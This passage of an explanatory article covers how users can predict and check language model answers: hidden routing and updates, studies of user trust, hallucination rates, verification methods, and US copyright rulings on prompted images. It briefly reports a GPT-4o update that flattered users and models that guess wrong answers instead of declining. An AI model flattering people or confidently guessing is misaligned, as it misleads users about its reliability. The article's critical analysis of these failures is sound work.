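| Routing between models | Mostly hidden | The user picks the model | Which model would have done better |
| Updates | Sometimes announced | The user decides when to install them | How the new version will behave |

System instructions are text that a company puts at the start of every conversation, for example to set the model's tone. They can produce behavior that looks like a quirk of the model. Anthropic began publishing the instructions for its Claude apps in 2024, so companies can disclose them.

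Companies have been more guarded about written reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the full text, partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, from 2025, used a smaller model to condense long reasoning. Such a summary may not match the full reasoning, which may itself not match the model's computation. Some reasoning also passes between requests in a form meant only for machines. In a post about GPT-6 Astra, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a description of test software that preserves "opaque reasoning state" so that the model can reuse earlier work.

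Users may also not know which model answered or what prompt it received. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 with a router that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists one entry as Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that a second model can answer in place of the first. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) notes that ChatGPT automatically wrote detailed prompts for the image generator DALL·E 3, so the image was made from a prompt the user had not written.

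Updates can change a model's behavior while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had begun to flatter them. Developers can often request a dated version to avoid such changes. OpenAI also provides a code called a system fingerprint, which can show developers that its systems have changed but not what changed.

People who run open models such as Qwen on their own machines avoid most of these problems. They can keep the same version for years, read all the reasoning and record every activation. They usually don't have the training data, though a few developers, such as the research institute Ai2, have published theirs. Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can add instructions or change settings without telling them.

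### Guessing from one answer to the next

People who can't inspect a model's internals judge it by what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) explain in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* how a more capable model can then give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of calculus. If that user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while a user who asks the first model only arithmetic questions will get no wrong answers.

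To find out how people generalize, the team asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 judgments.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's expectations for the second. The researchers therefore trained a copy of BERT to find pairs where it would. On 492 new pairs, the model identified these fairly well, scoring 0.81 where guessing scores 0.5. A simple method based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. So people generalize in fairly consistent ways. The trained BERT also predicted that people are more likely to change their expectations after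 a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

These expectations were often wrong for Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights. It correctly worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after some swaps, then got an almost identical problem wrong. In another case, it calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. Participants who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

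Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their answers. If *b* is the person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

A belief of 0.8 therefore scores 0.8 if the model is right and 0.2α if it is wrong. The team divided the total score by the highest possible for that model. A larger α gives more weight to the model's wrong answers, which suits someone who will use a model only when almost certain that it is right.

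| Model | Uses it above 50% confidence | Above 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

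The last column counts a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, so the score almost entirely reflects people's average doubt about the answers that turn out to be wrong. A model gets almost no credit for giving fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong and people give each of its answers a 70% chance of being right, while another gets 500 wrong and people give each of its answers a 60% chance. The first model scores 0.33 and the second 0.40, although the second gives five times as many wrong answers. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs and on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. GPT-4's last place is evidence that people doubted its wrong answers a little less, but it doesn't justify preferring Alpaca for important work.

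### When human difficulty is a poor guide

Another natural way to predict a model is to assume that it will find easy what people find easy. Zhou and colleagues examined this in *Nature* in 2024, using models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They sorted answers into correct, wrong and avoidant (not really answering the question). As *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) summarizes their results, models trained to follow instructions were correct more often and varied less between prompts. But they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People checking the answers missed some errors, especially on difficult questions, where they most needed the model's help.

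Later studies of word puzzles found mismatches in both directions between what people and models find difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that more than 80% of human players found but models missed more than 92% of the time. For example, 84% of players found "illicit", but models missed it in 98% of attempts. The models agreed more with one another about which puzzles were hard than any of them did with people. Models read tokens rather than letters, so they may have spelling difficulties that people don't.

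*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. The researchers examined those puzzles but found no single explanation. How hard people found a puzzle was still some guide to how the other models would do. Aya Expanse, with 32 billion weights, solved 47% of the puzzles that people always got right and 18% of those they always got wrong. So a user who expects more errors on harder questions will usually be right on average, but can't safely assume that a model will answer an easy question correctly.

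### What longer explanations do to confidence

A model's next-token probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. In the study, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They saw the model's explanation but not its probabilities.

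The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and always telling the two apart would score 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, these participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

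A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On that task, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" and no reasons. The evidence favored no real difference between the two scores.

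When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probabilities, participants judged the model's answers more accurately, but they did not choose better answers themselves. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and they went with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong is much more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

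The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would be misled in everyday use, because the mix of questions was deliberately chosen to make the answers uncertain, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. The models are also old. But hosted services still mostly present answers in sentences without probabilities, and a fluent explanation can make a newer model's wrong answer convincing too.

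### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or make something up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and no answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. The *AA-Omniscience* index subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In the first results, published by Artificial Analysis (2025), all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

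The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model guessed at among those it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

These figures don't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. The table shows two imaginary models with the same guessing rates, each answering 1,000 questions.

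| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right | Right minus wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer | 700 | 177 | 123 | 80% | 52 |
| Guesses on 4% | 500 | 20 | 480 | 96% | 48 |

The first model has the better overall result if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the second model has a much better result. A low guessing rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. The lowest rate on an earlier list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

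Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which can look very different. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company changed the model's rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. A model can have a rate of 2% on one test and 59% on another. For example, if it answers 97% of easy questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the remaining 3%, fewer than 2% of its answers will be wrong. To interpret a published rate, users need to know how hard the questions were and what the rate is a percentage of.

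### Checks that users can make

The simplest check is to ask the same question again in a new conversation. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong or the question has no single answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because repetition exposes only errors that vary between runs. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and that it confidently miscounts the Rs in "strawberry". A few runs can also miss rare failures, and even a model that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten out of ten right.

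Rewording a question can expose errors that depend on how it is phrased. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score, which requires a model to follow an instruction in all ten versions of a prompt. For instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% on the stricter measure, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 83% to 40%.

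Users can also remove irrelevant details. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that adding one irrelevant detail lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points. The drop was about 21 points on tasks that a model solved at least half the time without the detail. A user who has seen a model do well on clean textbook problems could expect too much of it on a real problem with irrelevant details.

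Checking the answer itself is usually better. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that it is 89 × 97. Programmers can run code, and accountants can check whether the totals match. These checks work even when the model makes the same mistake in every run. But a test covers only the cases that someone thought to include, and the expected answers may be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad questions and wrong labels accounted for most of the apparent errors on many well-known tests. Cleaning up one of these tests reduced the models' average number of errors from 56.2 to 9.9. The best models of the time still made some mistakes on simple tasks.

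When a model cites sources for a factual claim, a user can open them to check it. The cited page may not exist, or may not support the claim. If the page does support the claim, the user has a good reason to believe it without having to trust the model. The citation doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim, since a model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then find a page to match.

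A model's stated uncertainty is the least dependable of these checks. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right and says it is 75% sure of every one. Its confidence is right on average but does not show which 25 answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that on realistic factual questions, confidence signals usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones, on the scale that Steyvers and colleagues used. With signals this weak, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. In the economics exam, models could recognize the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. It is still worth checking an answer when a model expresses doubt, because checking takes little effort, but a model's confidence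 is not a good reason to skip the check.

All these methods compare a model's inputs with its outputs. They can show users how far to rely on a model but not which procedure it follows, so users could not use them to distinguish a Clock network from a Pizza network.

### Can a prompt make someone an author?

The difference between asking for an output and controlling it has legal consequences. U.S. copyright law protects a human author's original expression but not ideas. In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors of a model's output.

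The Office compared prompts to the instructions a client gives an artist. Under earlier court decisions, someone who commissions a sculpture and makes detailed suggestions is not its author, because the sculptor turns the idea into a particular work. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture lacked the highly detailed wood requested in the prompt. The cat's breed, coloring and expression were not specified in the prompt, and neither was the human hand it used to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

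In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times does not strengthen a user's claim to copyright in the resulting picture, because the user is "re-rolling" the dice and then accepting a result. Effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright. The Office also mentioned that some systems rewrite prompts internally, which makes the connection between the user's words and the picture even less direct.

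The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed in comments to the Office, arguing that a person should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception. Other commenters pointed out that a wildlife photographer doesn't decide when an animal walks into the frame, and that Jackson Pollock didn't control exactly where his paint landed. The Office replied that the photographer chooses the angle and exposure, and that Pollock chose the colors and layers and applied the paint with his own movements.

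The variation in the cat from one image to the next is the weakest evidence in the Office's case. The Office notes in its report that users of the image generator Midjourney can set a seed and get nearly the same picture again. A seed makes the output repeatable but gives the user no more control over the cat's breed. The Office seems to recognize this, since it says the issue is control rather than predictability. The details Gemini filled in are much better evidence, but they would be weaker evidence if the prompt were very specific and the model followed it closely. The Office accepts that better technology could change its conclusion.

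The U.S. Copyright Office's position allows copyright in some work that uses AI. People can protect their own drawings or text if these remain recognizable in the output, and they can protect their creative changes to the output or creative arrangements of it. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works created using AI, according to its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

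The Copyright Office filed that document in a case about *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen made it with Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and sued when the Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq, he argues that using many prompts shows enough originality and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. The Office says Allen could probably have registered his own edits if he had excluded the part that Midjourney generated. Law360's latest entry for *Allen v. Perlmutter* is the Office's filing in January 2026, and it lists no ruling.

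Another case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, ended without resolving Allen's question. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Stephen Thaler had told the Copyright Office that a machine created his image autonomously, so the courts did not have to decide how much control a person can exert through prompts.
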